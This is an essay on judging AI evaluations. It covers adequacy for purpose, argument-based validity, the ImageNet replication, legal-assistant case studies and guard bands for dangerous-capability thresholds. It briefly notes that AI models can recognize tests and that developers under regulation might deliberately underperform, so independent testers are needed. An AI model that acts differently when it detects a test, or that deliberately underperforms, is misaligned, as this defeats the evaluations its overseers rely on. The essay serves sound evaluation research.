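In one of Parker's examples, a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases from human activity caused most of the warming since 1950. If she correctly concludes that they did, the model was adequate in that instance, even if she would often go wrong when using it to explain other changes in the climate. The standard is higher for a model to be adequate for a type of use. For example, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center might use a model to predict whether the sea will rise above a dangerous level at certain places in the next 48 hours. The model is adequate for this if they are very likely to be right whenever they follow their usual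 procedure in usual conditions. How likely they need to be depends partly on the stakes.

Anyone deciding whether to rely on a test needs it to be adequate for a type of use, because its adequacy on a particular occasion may become known only afterwards. Parker thinks a tool is unlikely to be adequate for a type of use by luck, unless the type is so narrow that it covers only a few occasions. "Choosing between these two assistants this October" would be too narrow.

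A tool is either adequate for a purpose or not, but it can be more or less fit for one. Parker treats a purpose that people can achieve to a greater or lesser extent as a ranked set of achievements, {*P*_min, …, *P*_max}, from the least that is acceptable to the most anyone wants. The higher the achievement a tool is adequate for, the fitter it is. The retailer might want to estimate accuracy in real chats to within 2 points but accept an estimate within 10. A test that is nearly always within 4 points is fitter than one that is nearly always within 8, and a test that is usually 12 points out is not fit for this purpose at all. OpenAI's simulated conversations predicted the direction of large changes in misbehaviour better than they predicted exact rates, so they seem fit to a low degree.

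Parker means her definitions to cover tools other than models, but her examples come from science, and applying them to AI evaluations is a further step. Unlike a hurricane, which does not react to its forecast, a developer can train on a benchmark and an AI model can recognize a test, so an AI evaluation may stop being adequate sooner than a storm model would.

### What a tool has to fit

According to Parker, a tool has to suit the target it represents, the user, the method of use, the circumstances and the goal all at once. Representing the target accurately is not enough. A set of equations may be very accurate but so complex that users can't find the explanation in them. A delicate physical model may be useless in a classroom where vibrations disturb it.

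The retailer's test can likewise be adequate for an analyst who knows to subtract 12 points from the score and inadequate for a manager who doesn't. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, describe a similar case with a rain gauge that catches too little rain in wind. A meteorologist can correct the readings if she has wind speeds and an equation relating wind to lost rain. Bokulich and Parker call data "adequate given resources" if a user could achieve the purpose with the knowledge and equipment available to her.

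It can be fair to call the test inadequate even though the manager made the mistake. Parker argues that the verdict applies only to those uses, and that the best remedy may be to change something other than the tool. The retailer could print the corrected figure beside the score, which would cost much less than writing a new test.

### What follows for distortion

On this account, a more realistic test is not necessarily more adequate for its purpose. Parker discusses a model that planners used to compare water policies for the Rhine delta up to 2100. They had to explore many options within a five-year programme, so the model had to be fast as well as accurate enough. An AI developer that produces 40 candidate versions of an assistant every night has a similar problem. Testing them on single questions with automatic grading might take an hour, while testing them in long chats checked by people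 might take a fortnight. The quick test is more distorted but better for discarding the worst ten candidates, as long as those candidates also do badly in long chats.

A prediction may also be accurate because large errors in the model offset each other, rather than because every error is small. Accuracy that depends on offsetting errors can disappear when circumstances change. The retailer's model judge accepts about 43% of wrong replies, but this hardly affected its overall figure because most replies were correct. If the true accuracy were 60%, its figure would be nearly 75%. The judge is therefore adequate for estimating the accuracy of a good assistant on those questions, but not that of a poor one.

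For this reason, evaluators often can't judge one component of a test without knowing what the others do. Parker points out that weather forecasters correct known biases after their models have run, so a forecast can be accurate even when the model's output is biased. Similarly, the judge's leniency would do little harm if staff reread every reply it accepted.

People should therefore say how they expect a test to work before they inspect its parts. A lenient judge is evidence against the test if the retailer expected every part to be accurate. But if the retailer expected a lenient judge to offset unusually hard questions, the leniency is part of what it predicted, and it should next check whether the questions are hard enough.

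### Testing whether a test is adequate

Parker describes how to find out whether a model is adequate by examining its construction, checking its components, and testing its adequacy directly and indirectly. The retailer can apply all of these methods to an evaluation.

Suppose a shop has replaced the single questions in its test of an AI assistant with 100 chats of eight messages each, in which staff play the customers. The supplier updates the assistant every month. The purpose of the test is to tell whether the new version will correctly answer at least 85% of questions in real chats. The type of use is monthly testing by the shop's own staff, who follow a written procedure for each update in ordinary trading weeks.

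Staff can start by examining how the test is built before they run it. This is sometimes enough to reject a tool. Parker gives the example of a climate model that can't show how the ocean's internal dynamics will change because it leaves them out. In the same way, the old single questions could not show whether an assistant remembers earlier messages. The new chats include earlier messages, corrections and questions about two orders at once. But staff spell properly and know the product names, so the design gives only moderate support.

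Parker notes that some engineers set requirements for each component in advance, such as a maximum error of 5%. The retailer could decide that its judge may accept no more than one wrong reply in ten. The current judge would fail by a wide margin, and nothing else in this test obviously compensates for its errors, so the retailer should replace the judge or have people grade the chats.

A direct test uses the evaluation as intended and checks whether it achieves its purpose. Each month, staff compare the test's pass or fail verdict with the accuracy of a large random sample of real replies. Even 12 correct verdicts in a row would be fairly weak evidence, because a test that is right only 78% of the time would produce such a run about once in 20 attempts. To show with the same confidence that the test is right at least 95% of the time, staff would need 59 correct verdicts in a row, which would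 take almost five years. Some of the versions must also be close to the requirement, because almost any test will correctly classify versions that are far above or far below it.

Another difficulty is that the shop releases only versions that pass, so staff never learn whether a rejected version would have been good enough. They could find out by having a rejected version draft replies to real customers and checking each reply before sending it. Such a trial may not be possible when the evaluation is for a dangerous ability. Parker makes the same point about a nuclear reactor, where nobody wants to wait for a breach to learn whether a model correctly predicts how radioactive material would spread.

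An indirect test measures how well the tool works in other situations. The reactor's scientists could check their model against the spread of other materials in other places, but success on flat ground would give only weak support if the reactor stood among hills. The retailer might try its procedure at a sister company that sells furniture and has already checked thousands of real chats. Agreement with those checks would be encouraging, although furniture buyers probably ask more about delivery slots and less about returns.

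Staff could also change something and see whether the score changes as it should. The Rhine planners altered the dikes in their model and checked that flood damage fell by a plausible amount. The retailer could give the assistant last year's returns policy, which should lower its score on returns but not affect its answers about delivery.

Parker gives no formula for combining these results. She observes that the Rhine planners answered a series of questions about their model favourably and concluded that it was adequate, without explaining why those answers were sufficient. Her account is a better guide to which evidence to collect than to how much is enough, so a retailer with 12 correct verdicts, a poor judge and one encouraging comparison still has to decide for itself whether that evidence is sufficient.

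### Whether accuracy should come first

On a rival view, a representation is better the more accurately and completely it represents its target, and a perfect copy would be ideal. The best argument for this view is that purposes change. An accurate representation will serve many purposes, including some its makers never thought of, while one built for a single purpose may be useless for the next.

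Bokulich and Parker describe a case that seems to support this. NASA's Curiosity rover carried instruments that measured its movement and tilt so that it could cross Mars without tipping over. Geoscientists later used the same data to estimate how gravity changed as the rover climbed Mount Sharp, which stands inside a crater. They inferred that the rock below was too porous for sediment ever to have buried the crater to the mountain's full height of 5 kilometres. If the engineers had recorded only whether the rover was in danger of tipping over, the data would have served their purpose but been no use to the geoscientists.

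But the geoscientists first had to recalibrate the data and correct for factors that affected gravity measurements. "More accurate" can also mean different things to different users. In the rain gauge example, wind distorts the reading for a meteorologist who wants to measure rainfall. Another meteorologist, who already knows the rainfall, could use the same reading to estimate the wind speed. If the first published only the corrected rainfall, the second would lose the information she needed.

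*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) makes a related argument about AI. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task people might use it for, and real problems may be harder or easier than those in a benchmark. The paper therefore favours measuring a model's underlying capabilities over its performance on particular benchmarks. This is a strong reason to collect rich information about a model, and that information would help the retailer narrow twenty assistants down to three. But the retailer would still have to check that a model with excellent reading and reasoning follows the shop's returns policy.

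The two views differ less in practice than they seem to. Parker accepts that highly accurate models are desirable for many purposes, and that scientists may study a model's accuracy before they have a particular use in mind. She denies that accuracy alone determines which model is best to use, because people with limited time and understanding are often better served by a simpler one. She seems to be right about AI evaluations, since their users have to act before the next model arrives.

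### Vague purposes and convenient changes of purpose

Judging tools by their purpose is easy to abuse, because an evaluator can state the purpose so loosely that any test would pass. Almost any benchmark could "inform the debate about AI safety", for example. Parker acknowledges that people often state purposes ambiguously. She says evaluators must first settle what the purpose is and what would count as achieving it, which can take considerable work. *Beyond the microscope* (2025), on measuring the diversity of microbes, also emphasizes clearly defined purposes.

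*The Benchmark Trap* asks for a definition of "mathematical ability" suited to a specific purpose and context. A school that wants help with marking needs a model that can find the line where a pupil went wrong, while a research mathematician may care far more about new proofs. If a benchmark's stated purpose is only "measuring mathematical ability", nobody can tell which of these uses it is for, or whether it has failed. A usable statement of purpose describes a result that would count as failure, such as recommending a marking assistant that misses more than one in 20 of pupils' mistakes.

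Vagueness is therefore a correctable fault in how people apply the standard. Changing the purpose after a bad result is harder to police, partly because it is sometimes right. Katzav, a critic of the adequacy view, objects that scientists often can't tell whether a climate model is adequate for predicting long-term change within a stated margin. He proposes asking instead whether its results show real possibilities. Parker replies that this is just another purpose, and she recommends moving to an easier one when the evidence doesn't show that a model is adequate for the first.

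An AI developer could follow this advice honestly. If a test turns out to be unable to rule out a danger, the developer can still use it to find examples of dangerous behaviour, as long as the developer withdraws the claim that the danger is absent and reconsiders any release that depended on that claim.

### A benchmark whose makers never meet its users

The retailer writes its own test and acts on the result, so the same people know how the test works and what it is for. Wallis (2026) argues in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* that when different groups generate and use data, this separation can prevent adequacy for purpose from being a good evaluative tool. Her example is microbiome bioinformatics, the use of computers to analyse data about communities of microbes.

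Separating the producers of data from its users causes trouble because the producers can't check their data against purposes they have never heard of, and the users may not know which choices the producers made, even when those choices matter greatly. Tulodziecki argues in *Data can be underdetermined too* that different ways of generating RNA sequencing data can lead to incompatible data sets, often with no way to decide between them.

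Bokulich and Parker, whose view Wallis challenges, recommended that producers record why they collected data and what they did to the data afterwards. A later user can then work out which errors the producers tried hardest to avoid and which they probably tolerated, but only if the records are good. *A cost and community perspective on the barriers to microbiome data reuse* (2025) surveyed more than 700 microbiome researchers, many of whom reported that problems with such records hindered them. Records of AI evaluations are hardly better, since almost all the published results examined for Evaluation Cards omitted at least one basic setting.

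Public benchmarks are an extreme case of this separation. Benchmarks are often open to anyone, as *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) notes, so the makers of a coding benchmark may never hear from the hospital that uses it to choose a programming assistant.

Wallis's objection is a convincing reason not to ask the makers to certify a benchmark for every use. It is a weaker reason to reject the standard itself, because Parker's definition refers to types of user, so the makers need not meet the individual users. They can state that they have checked the benchmark only for comparing models on short Python tasks under a particular harness. The hospital then has to find out whether its own work is similar enough, perhaps by trying two assistants on 50 of its past faults.

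Evaluation makers who don't know their users also have good reason to adopt part of the accuracy-first view. Correct answer keys, low grading error and full records of the test conditions help with almost every purpose. Other choices help some users but hurt others. For example, very hard questions distinguish between the best models, but an ordinary mix gives a better estimate of everyday performance. When one score can't serve both groups, makers can publish two clearly labeled scores, as ARC Prize did for its two harnesses.

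This division of labour fails when users can't do their part. A small charity, for example, may have no past cases to test a model on and nobody to check its answers. It would do better to rely on an organisation that has tested models for similar work than on a leaderboard.

A benchmark that works well as a public leaderboard may be inadequate for regulation, because regulatory use can change developers' incentives. On a leaderboard, a developer benefits from a high score, so evaluators mainly need to look for contamination and tuning. If a high score on the same questions brought extra legal duties, the developer would benefit from a low one. It would have little reason to look for the settings that bring out the model's best performance, and some reason to avoid them. A regulator that adopted the benchmark would therefore need independent testers to look for those settings and check for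 deliberate underperformance.

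## Tracing the inference from a score to a claim

Evaluators can use Michael Kane's argument-based approach to put together the evidence that Parker says they should collect. Like Messick, Kane calls an interpretation or use of scores valid, not the test itself. An interpretation or use is valid to the degree that evidence supports each step from the score to the conclusion. It may be valid to interpret the retailer's 90% as showing that the assistant answers single questions about shop policy well, but it is invalid to use that score to conclude that the assistant can work unsupervised.

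The psychologist Denny Borsboom instead calls a test valid if the attribute it measures exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, by the philosophers Timo Freiesleben and Sebastian Zezulka, treats this view as compatible with Kane's, because Borsboom's concerns what exists and Kane's concerns what people are justified in concluding. It adopts Kane's approach for machine-learning benchmarks.

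### Four steps

The method has four steps:

1. State the intended inference, including how far it is meant to reach.
2. State the conditions under which it would hold.
3. Gather evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the inference to what the evidence supports, then check it again.

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the underlying logic as

*M*(*F*) ∧ *A* → *I*,

where *M*(*F*) is the measured performance of a set of models *F*, *A* is the set of assumptions and *I* is the inference. The measurements support the inference only in combination with the assumptions.

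Suppose the retailer wants to infer that its assistant will answer at least 85% of questions correctly in real chats. The inference holds only if, among other things, the 200 questions resemble what customers ask, the reference answers are right, the judge marks accurately, and accuracy doesn't fall as chats get longer. If the score drops in the longer chats that staff act out, the last condition fails and the retailer has to narrow its claim to single questions.

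Kane compares the steps of such an argument to the spans of a bridge, which is useless if any span fails. Evaluators should therefore look for the weakest condition first. If nobody had tried a long chat, checking the reference answers a third time would add very little to the retailer's case.

### Five kinds of inference

Every claim has its own conditions, but many arguments share the same steps. Freiesleben and Zezulka identify five.

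| Inference | What someone concludes from the score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model would do as well on new data of the same kind | The test data are independent of the model, come as a random sample from one source, and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would do as well on other relevant benchmarks | Performance holds up on related problems and data, and the score is informative about other metrics |
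| Conceptualization | It does as well at the task in general | The test problem captures the essentials of the task, the data represent its categories, and the metric reflects success |
| Predictability | No model could do better than the best score so far | The models are diverse, the data are plentiful, and they include the relevant information |
| Decision | Someone should act on the score in a certain way | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair to different groups, and has no harmful wider effects |

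These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, and a modest claim may need only a weaker version.

A low top score is easy to mistake for a limit on how predictable an outcome is. In 2017, sociologists ran a competition to predict how the lives of American teenagers had turned out, using 15 years of survey data. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best of 160 models scored 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. These scores support the conclusion that predictions from the information usually available are likely to be poor. They don't show that the outcomes are unpredictable, because the survey had 12,942 variables but only 4,242 families, and it left out things that mattered, such as the support one child had from people outside her immediate family. Similarly, when every AI model stops at 70% on a test, the cause may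 be a faulty answer key.

A decision based on a score always needs its own argument. According to Kane, a sound interpretation of a score doesn't justify using the score, and it remains sound even if the score is used badly. The retailer's 90% could be an accurate estimate and still be a poor reason to let the assistant handle questions about dangerous products.

### ImageNet

For years, researchers treated scores on the ImageNet classification challenge as a measure of progress in computer vision. In the challenge, a program has to assign each photograph in a labelled collection to one of 1,000 classes. Between 2010 and 2015, the reported error rate fell from 28.2% to 3.57%. Freiesleben and Zezulka ask whether this shows that programs had become better at classifying images in general. That inference requires three of the five steps: generalization, extrapolation and conceptualization.

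The least secure condition for generalization is that the test data are independent of the models. Researchers had reused the same ImageNet images for years, keeping whatever changes raised the score, so the models might have adapted to those images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by running the old models on a new test set of 10,000 images. They took the photographs from the same website as the originals and a similar period, and followed the original labelling procedure as closely as they could.

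| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

Recht and colleagues describe the drops as 11% to 14%, by which they mean percentage points. In relative terms, AlexNet lost 22% of its original accuracy and PNASNet lost 13%.

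A drop of this kind can have three causes:

original score − new score = adaptation to the old test + difference between the two sets of images + luck.

With 10,000 images, luck accounts for at most about one point of the drop. The newer, more accurate models tended to lose less, whereas adaptation to the old test should have made them lose more, because their developers had the most earlier results to learn from. A model's accuracy on the new test was roughly 1.11 times its accuracy on the old one, minus 20.2 points, so a gain of 10 points on the old test went with a gain of about 11 on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

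Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explained why in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. To make the new images as easy to recognise as the old ones, Recht's team had shown each candidate to about ten people and recorded how many accepted its label. With so few people, each image's acceptance rate depended partly on chance. Most candidates from the website were harder to recognise than the images in ImageNet, so when nine in ten people accepted a candidate, that rate was more likely to be too high than too low. The team matched the two sets on these rates, which made the new images harder to recognise than the old ones.

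When Engstrom and colleagues showed images from both sets to 40 people each, the average acceptance rate was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Most of the apparent distortion in the original test therefore came from the way it was measured. Subtracting 12 points from an ImageNet score to correct it would probably have made it less accurate as an estimate for images of the original difficulty. The result about rankings is much safer, because all the models faced the same harder images.

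Extrapolation concerns how the models perform on other collections of images. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study in which 16 models trained on ImageNet ranked in almost the same order on other classification tasks as on ImageNet. On two newer datasets, LAIONet and ImageNot, accuracy fell substantially but the order remained stable. Small corruptions of an image can also cause sharp drops in accuracy. Changing the metric has little effect on the order, although the gaps between models shrink when experts allow several correct labels per image.

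Conceptualization depends more on whether ImageNet's version of the task fairly represents image classification than on data. Its 1,000 classes cover a wide range, but the organisers added 90 breeds of dog to make the challenge harder. Each photograph has one official label, although about 20% have several plausible ones. To allow for this, programs could make five guesses and were counted as right if the official label was among them. A program could therefore guess "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer and get full marks, while one that named two other kinds of schnauzer, along with the street sign and mailbox behind the dog, would get none.

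The evidence supports a narrower inference than the original one, that a model ranking clearly higher on ImageNet is very likely to be better at classifying images in general. The distortion is therefore tolerable for tracking progress but not for stating error rates. A company that needed 80% accuracy on its own photographs could not rely on PNASNet's ImageNet score of 82.9%, since the same model got 72.2% on images that people had tried hard to make equivalent to ImageNet's.

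Even ImageNet's ranking doesn't show which of two leading models is better, because the models that came first and fourth on the old test scored within a tenth of a point of each other on the new one. Rankings on other benchmarks are not always as stable. Changing the harness reordered the models in CheatBench, and correcting the grading removed most of Gemini's lead on PHYBench. Researchers know ImageNet's rankings are stable because they checked, and users of a newer benchmark would have to check its rankings too.

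### When two sound results don't connect

Every step of the ImageNet argument is about programs that sort photographs. The case for deploying a product usually combines studies by different people, who may have tested different things. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that good evidence for each study doesn't add up to good evidence for the combination. In symbols,

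Warr(*C*₁) ∧ Warr(*C*₂) ⇏ Warr(*C*₂ ∘ *C*₁).

Warr(*C*) means that the evidence for inference *C* is good enough for its declared use, and *C*₂ ∘ *C*₁ is the argument formed by making inference *C*₁ and then *C*₂. Kane had already written that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link. Reynolds adds that someone first has to check whether the inferences connect to each other.

In one of his hypothetical examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and a separate study finds that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a legal research tool. Both results can be correct without the reviewed memos being reliable. The tool might still overlook an important precedent in 20% of cases, which would make those memos seriously defective. Neither study would detect this problem, because the benchmark supplied the texts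 instead of testing whether the model could find them, and the review study counted only invented citations.

Evaluators can catch such gaps by comparing where one study ends with where the next begins. Reynolds lists five things that have to match: the system, the cases, the operating conditions, the outcome and the period. If any of them differs, evaluators need separate evidence to connect the two studies. Here the system changes from a bare model to a search tool, and the outcome changes from correct answers to invented citations, but describing both studies as tests of "legal work" hides these changes.

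In a similar real case, companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) because the tools retrieve material from trusted legal databases. Reynolds cites a preregistered evaluation by Magesh and colleagues (2025) that found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries for both the LexisNexis and the Thomson Reuters tools. The Thomson Reuters tool also gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. The databases may well have been reliable, but nobody had shown that this made the answers reliable. The rates may have changed since then, but the argument would have the same gap for any new tool advertised this way.

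An argument can also fail when all five things match. Suppose two systems each draft 100 memos for the same requests. System A has the higher benchmark score and produces 10 defective drafts, while System B produces 30. Lawyers review the drafts and catch 36 of the 40 defective ones, or 90%. If that rate applied to both systems, one defective memo from A and three from B would remain after review. But A's mistakes may be mostly omissions, which are hard to notice, and B's mostly invented citations, which are easy to check. If the lawyers catch 6 of A's 10 defective drafts and all 30 of B's, four defective memos from A remain and none from B.

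The general formula shows what went wrong. If *B* is the benchmark result, *D* the state of the draft and *Z* the state of the final memo, then

*P*(*Z* | *B*) = Σ_*d* *P*(*Z* | *D* = *d*, *B*) *P*(*D* = *d* | *B*).

The calculation needs a separate catch rate for each benchmark result. The average of 90% is accurate for all the drafts together, but it hides the difference that matters when choosing between the systems. Recognizing this problem required knowing that lawyers overlook omissions more easily than invented citations. Comparing the descriptions of the two studies would not have revealed it.

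### A law firm tests its own assistant

Reynolds works through a longer example in which an employment-law firm in Ontario considers an AI research assistant. The developer reports a high legal-reasoning score for the underlying model. The firm tests the finished product on its own work, using 200 past requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable and 200 about how much notice a dismissed employee should get. Before seeing any output, two lawyers list the authorities each memo must cite. The firm also tests the assistant with irrelevant but similar-looking cases placed near the top of its search results. The figures below are invented.

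| Type of request | Search results | Defective drafts | Defective memos after review | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause | Ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Supported |
| Termination clause | Irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Unresolved |
| Notice period | Ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Rejected |
| Notice period | Irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | Rejected |

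The firm had decided in advance to accept a use only if it could be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of reviewed memos were defective, and if no memo contained an untraceable citation. One defect in 200 memos gives an upper bound of 2.35%, which is within the limit. Two defects give 3.11%, which is inconclusive because the true rate could still be well below 3%, so the firm would need more cases. Notice periods fail both conditions, because even the lower bound with ordinary search results is 5.9%, and the lawyers missed two untraceable citations.

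These results would justify using the assistant for termination clauses, with the same review procedure and software version. They would not show that the developer's benchmark score meant anything for the firm's work. The firm tested only one system, so it can't tell whether higher scores go with fewer defects. To find out, it would have to run several systems on the same requests. The local study takes the place of the benchmark instead of confirming it, a relation Reynolds calls replacement. This is often the better option for a buyer, who needs to know about its own memos and doesn't need to settle the model's general legal ability. A firm that can't run 400 test cases could check fewer closed files and approve a narrower use.

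Pooling the two types of request would have misled the firm. With equal numbers of each, the defect rate under ordinary search is 19 in 400, or 4.75%, and the firm would reject a use that works. If nine in ten of its requests concerned termination clauses, the weighted rate would be 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 9%, or 1.35%. The firm might approve both uses, although 9% of its memos about notice periods would be defective.

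An average can also make an unstable system look stable. Suppose someone adds irrelevant text to *N* questions and records the change δ_*i* in the score on each. The net change is

*L* = (1/*N*) Σ δ_*i*,

and the average size of the changes, ignoring their direction, is

INS = (1/*N*) Σ |δ_*i*|.

If half the scores rise by 0.20 and half fall by 0.20, *L* is 0 and INS is 0.20. Reynolds reports a similar pattern in 32 comparisons of models and benchmarks. The median absolute net change was 0.7 percentage points, while scores on single questions moved by a median of 6.8 points. The comparisons are not independent, because they share questions and related models, but they show that the average can stay nearly constant while scores on single questions change considerably.

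A question that the system always gets wrong has a change of zero under both formulas, so a serious error that occurs every time doesn't show up in either number. A developer who publishes only the average leaves out the changes for each question, which a firm needs to judge whether the system is robust, and the errors themselves, which a firm needs to judge whether the system is safe.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

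*Measurement to Meaning*, by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, offers a related method that starts by classifying the claim. The claim may be about a construct, such as reasoning, or a criterion, which people can measure directly, such as accuracy on textbook algebra questions. The wider the gap between what was measured and what someone claims, the more evidence the claim needs.

The paper's example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To claim a model can answer such questions, a developer mainly has to show that the test covers the subjects well and that the result holds for other questions and formats. To claim the model can answer scientific questions in general, the developer should also show that GPQA scores predict results on other scientific tests, such as real graduate exams. A claim about general reasoning needs much more,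 including evidence that the test measures reasoning rather than knowledge or memory.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) condenses the method into three questions for policymakers: what is the claim, what did the test measure, and do the two match? These questions are useful for checking a press release, but less useful when the claim contains a word like "reasoning", because nobody can check whether a test measures reasoning without some account of what reasoning is.

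### Whether the method leaves "reasoning" undefined

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, raises this objection to the argument-based approach that he and Zezulka had used. He thinks it gives much guidance on which conclusions a score supports but too little on what the score is supposed to measure. He also rejects Borsboom's approach for language models, because it requires that reasoning exist inside the model and cause its scores, and research on models' inner workings has so far mostly identified mechanisms for much narrower behaviours.

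His alternative, the nomological network, comes from a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. It defines a construct by its expected relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. In a leading theory of human abilities, for example, reasoning includes continuing number sequences and solving logical puzzles. People who reason well should tend to have good working memory, while their emotional intelligence may be unrelated. Researchers using this network would build a benchmark for each task, combine the results into a reasoning score, and check across many models whether that score rises with working memory but not with emotional intelligence.

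If the pattern doesn't appear, either the benchmark or the theory could be at fault. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design is still immature. But he concedes that a theory of human minds may not suit language models, and mentions studies suggesting that some models score very high on reasoning but very low on working memory. He keeps the human theory as a starting point because people who hear that a model "reasons" will expect of it what they would expect of a person.

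Kane would accept much of this. As Freiesleben notes, Kane distinguishes observable attributes from theoretical constructs and thinks inferences about constructs typically need a nomological network. Freiesleben and Zezulka also allow a theory of the construct as one more condition in the argument. The objection is therefore strongest against evaluators who follow Kane's steps without defining the construct, and it doesn't require anyone to abandon the steps.

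Reynolds replies that his method needs no definition of reasoning because it doesn't involve claiming that a model can reason. He adds that a law firm could not learn from even a well-supported network whether its lawyers will catch the assistant's mistakes. He cites a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues that gave language models psychological tests designed for people. The scores were related to one another much as the theory predicts, with models that scored higher for sexism tending to score higher for racism (a correlation of 0.47). But the tests didn't correctly rank the models by their behavior in matched practical tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions, so a recruiter who used these tests to find the least sexist model could have picked one whose behavior was among the most sexist.

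The relations can also change as models do. Reynolds describes an analysis of four benchmarks in which a single factor explained 92% of the variation between models in 2023 and 2024, but only 64% once newer reasoning models were included. Its author considers the result preliminary, and four benchmarks are too few to establish a second factor. Still, researchers who build a network for language models should expect to recheck it with each new type of model.

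The evidence an evaluator needs depends on the wording of the claim. The retailer can define correct help as replies that agree with shop policy and count them in real chats, without any theory of the assistant's mind. But "reasoning" is a theoretical term, so a developer who claims "graduate-level reasoning" should give readers both the theoretical network that defines the term and evidence that the model fits it. If the developer then recommends the model for diagnosing patients, the developer also needs results from diagnosis.

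## How much error a decision can bear

Every test has some error, and much of it doesn't change what people decide. Suppose the retailer requires 85% accuracy and its test scores are still 12 points too high. An assistant that scores 99% passes even after subtracting the 12 points, which leaves 87%, and one that scores 80% fails either way. The error changes the decision only for scores from 85% to just under 97%.

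The direction of the distortion matters as much as its size. If the test were 12 points too harsh, the verdict would be wrong only for scores from 73% to just under 85%, and the retailer would reject good assistants instead of accepting bad ones. Let *s* be the score, *T* the requirement and *d* the distortion, which is positive when the score is too high. Ignoring random error, the distortion can change the verdict only if *T* lies between *s* and *s* − *d*.

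Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, describe similar reasoning among the Rhine delta planners, who accepted errors in their fast model as long as these were too small to affect decisions. The planners only needed to know how large the error might be, not its exact size.

### Guard bands

Metrology, the science of measurement, has a standard way of allowing for error near a limit, described in a guide called JCGM 106. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) reproduces the guide. JCGM (2023), the joint committee of international bodies that wrote it, still lists it as its text on the subject.

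The method sets a tolerance limit on the true value, which nobody can observe directly, and an acceptance limit on the measured value. The gap between the two limits is the guard band.

For example, a regulation might allow at most 10 nanograms of mercury per litre of waste water. Suppose an inspector's measurements have a standard uncertainty (in effect, a standard error) of 0.5 nanograms per litre. If she accepts every sample that measures 10 or less, she will accept samples that measure exactly 10, which have a 50% chance of being over the limit. With a guard band of two standard uncertainties, she accepts only samples that measure 9 or less. A sample that measures exactly 9 has a 2.3% chance of being over the limit.

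A guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit, where it makes it harder to fail rather than harder to pass. If police use a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% and want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 km/h, they should issue a ticket only when the radar measures at least 107 km/h. They want to avoid punishing an innocent driver, whereas the inspector wants to avoid accepting polluted water.

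A wider guard band reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. Metrologists call the risk of accepting a bad item consumer's risk and the risk of rejecting a good one producer's risk, after the people each mistake usually harms. A more precise measurement can reduce both risks. Both are also low when few items are near the limit, as in a factory whose waste water is nearly always clean. Developers who test for dangerous abilities can't rely on this, because models keep becoming more capable and one will eventually score near the limit.

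JCGM 106 assumes that people have already corrected for every significant systematic effect they know about. A guard band covers the remaining uncertainty, including uncertainty about the correction. If the retailer skipped the correction and added a 3-point guard band for random error, it would still accept an assistant that scored 90% but was right only 78% of the time.

Even after a correction, a test may be unable to support a decision. Suppose the retailer wants to be 95% confident that an assistant's real accuracy is at least 85%. Only an error in one direction could lead it to accept a bad assistant, so it needs a one-sided bound, which lies 1.645 standard errors from the estimate. (The usual two-sided range extends 1.96.) If the estimate of the 12-point distortion has a standard error of 2 points, a perfect score gives a lower bound of

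100 − 12 − 1.645 × 2 = 84.7%.

No score on this test could justify letting the assistant work alone. The retailer would first have to estimate the correction more precisely or check the assistant's replies in real chats.

### Ruling a danger out and establishing it

The developer in the earlier example adds strong protections to any model that can complete at least 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. If the test has about 150 tasks, the standard error is about 4 points. The evaluators also think better prompts, better tools or larger budgets might have raised the score by up to 10 points. Weak elicitation of this kind can only make a model look less capable, so allowing for it can only raise the estimate.

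If the model scores 38%, the upper bound is

38 + 10 + 1.645 × 4 = 54.6%.

This is above 50%, so the score can't rule the danger out, although it is 12 points below the threshold. If the model scores 60%, the lower bound is

60 − 1.645 × 4 = 53.4%.

This score does establish the danger. The evaluators don't subtract the 10 points, because better elicitation could only strengthen this conclusion.

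| Score | Lower bound | Upper bound | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23.4% | 46.6% | Danger ruled out |
| 38% | 31.4% | 54.6% | Unresolved |
| 52% | 45.4% | 68.6% | Unresolved |
| 60% | 53.4% | 76.6% | Danger established |

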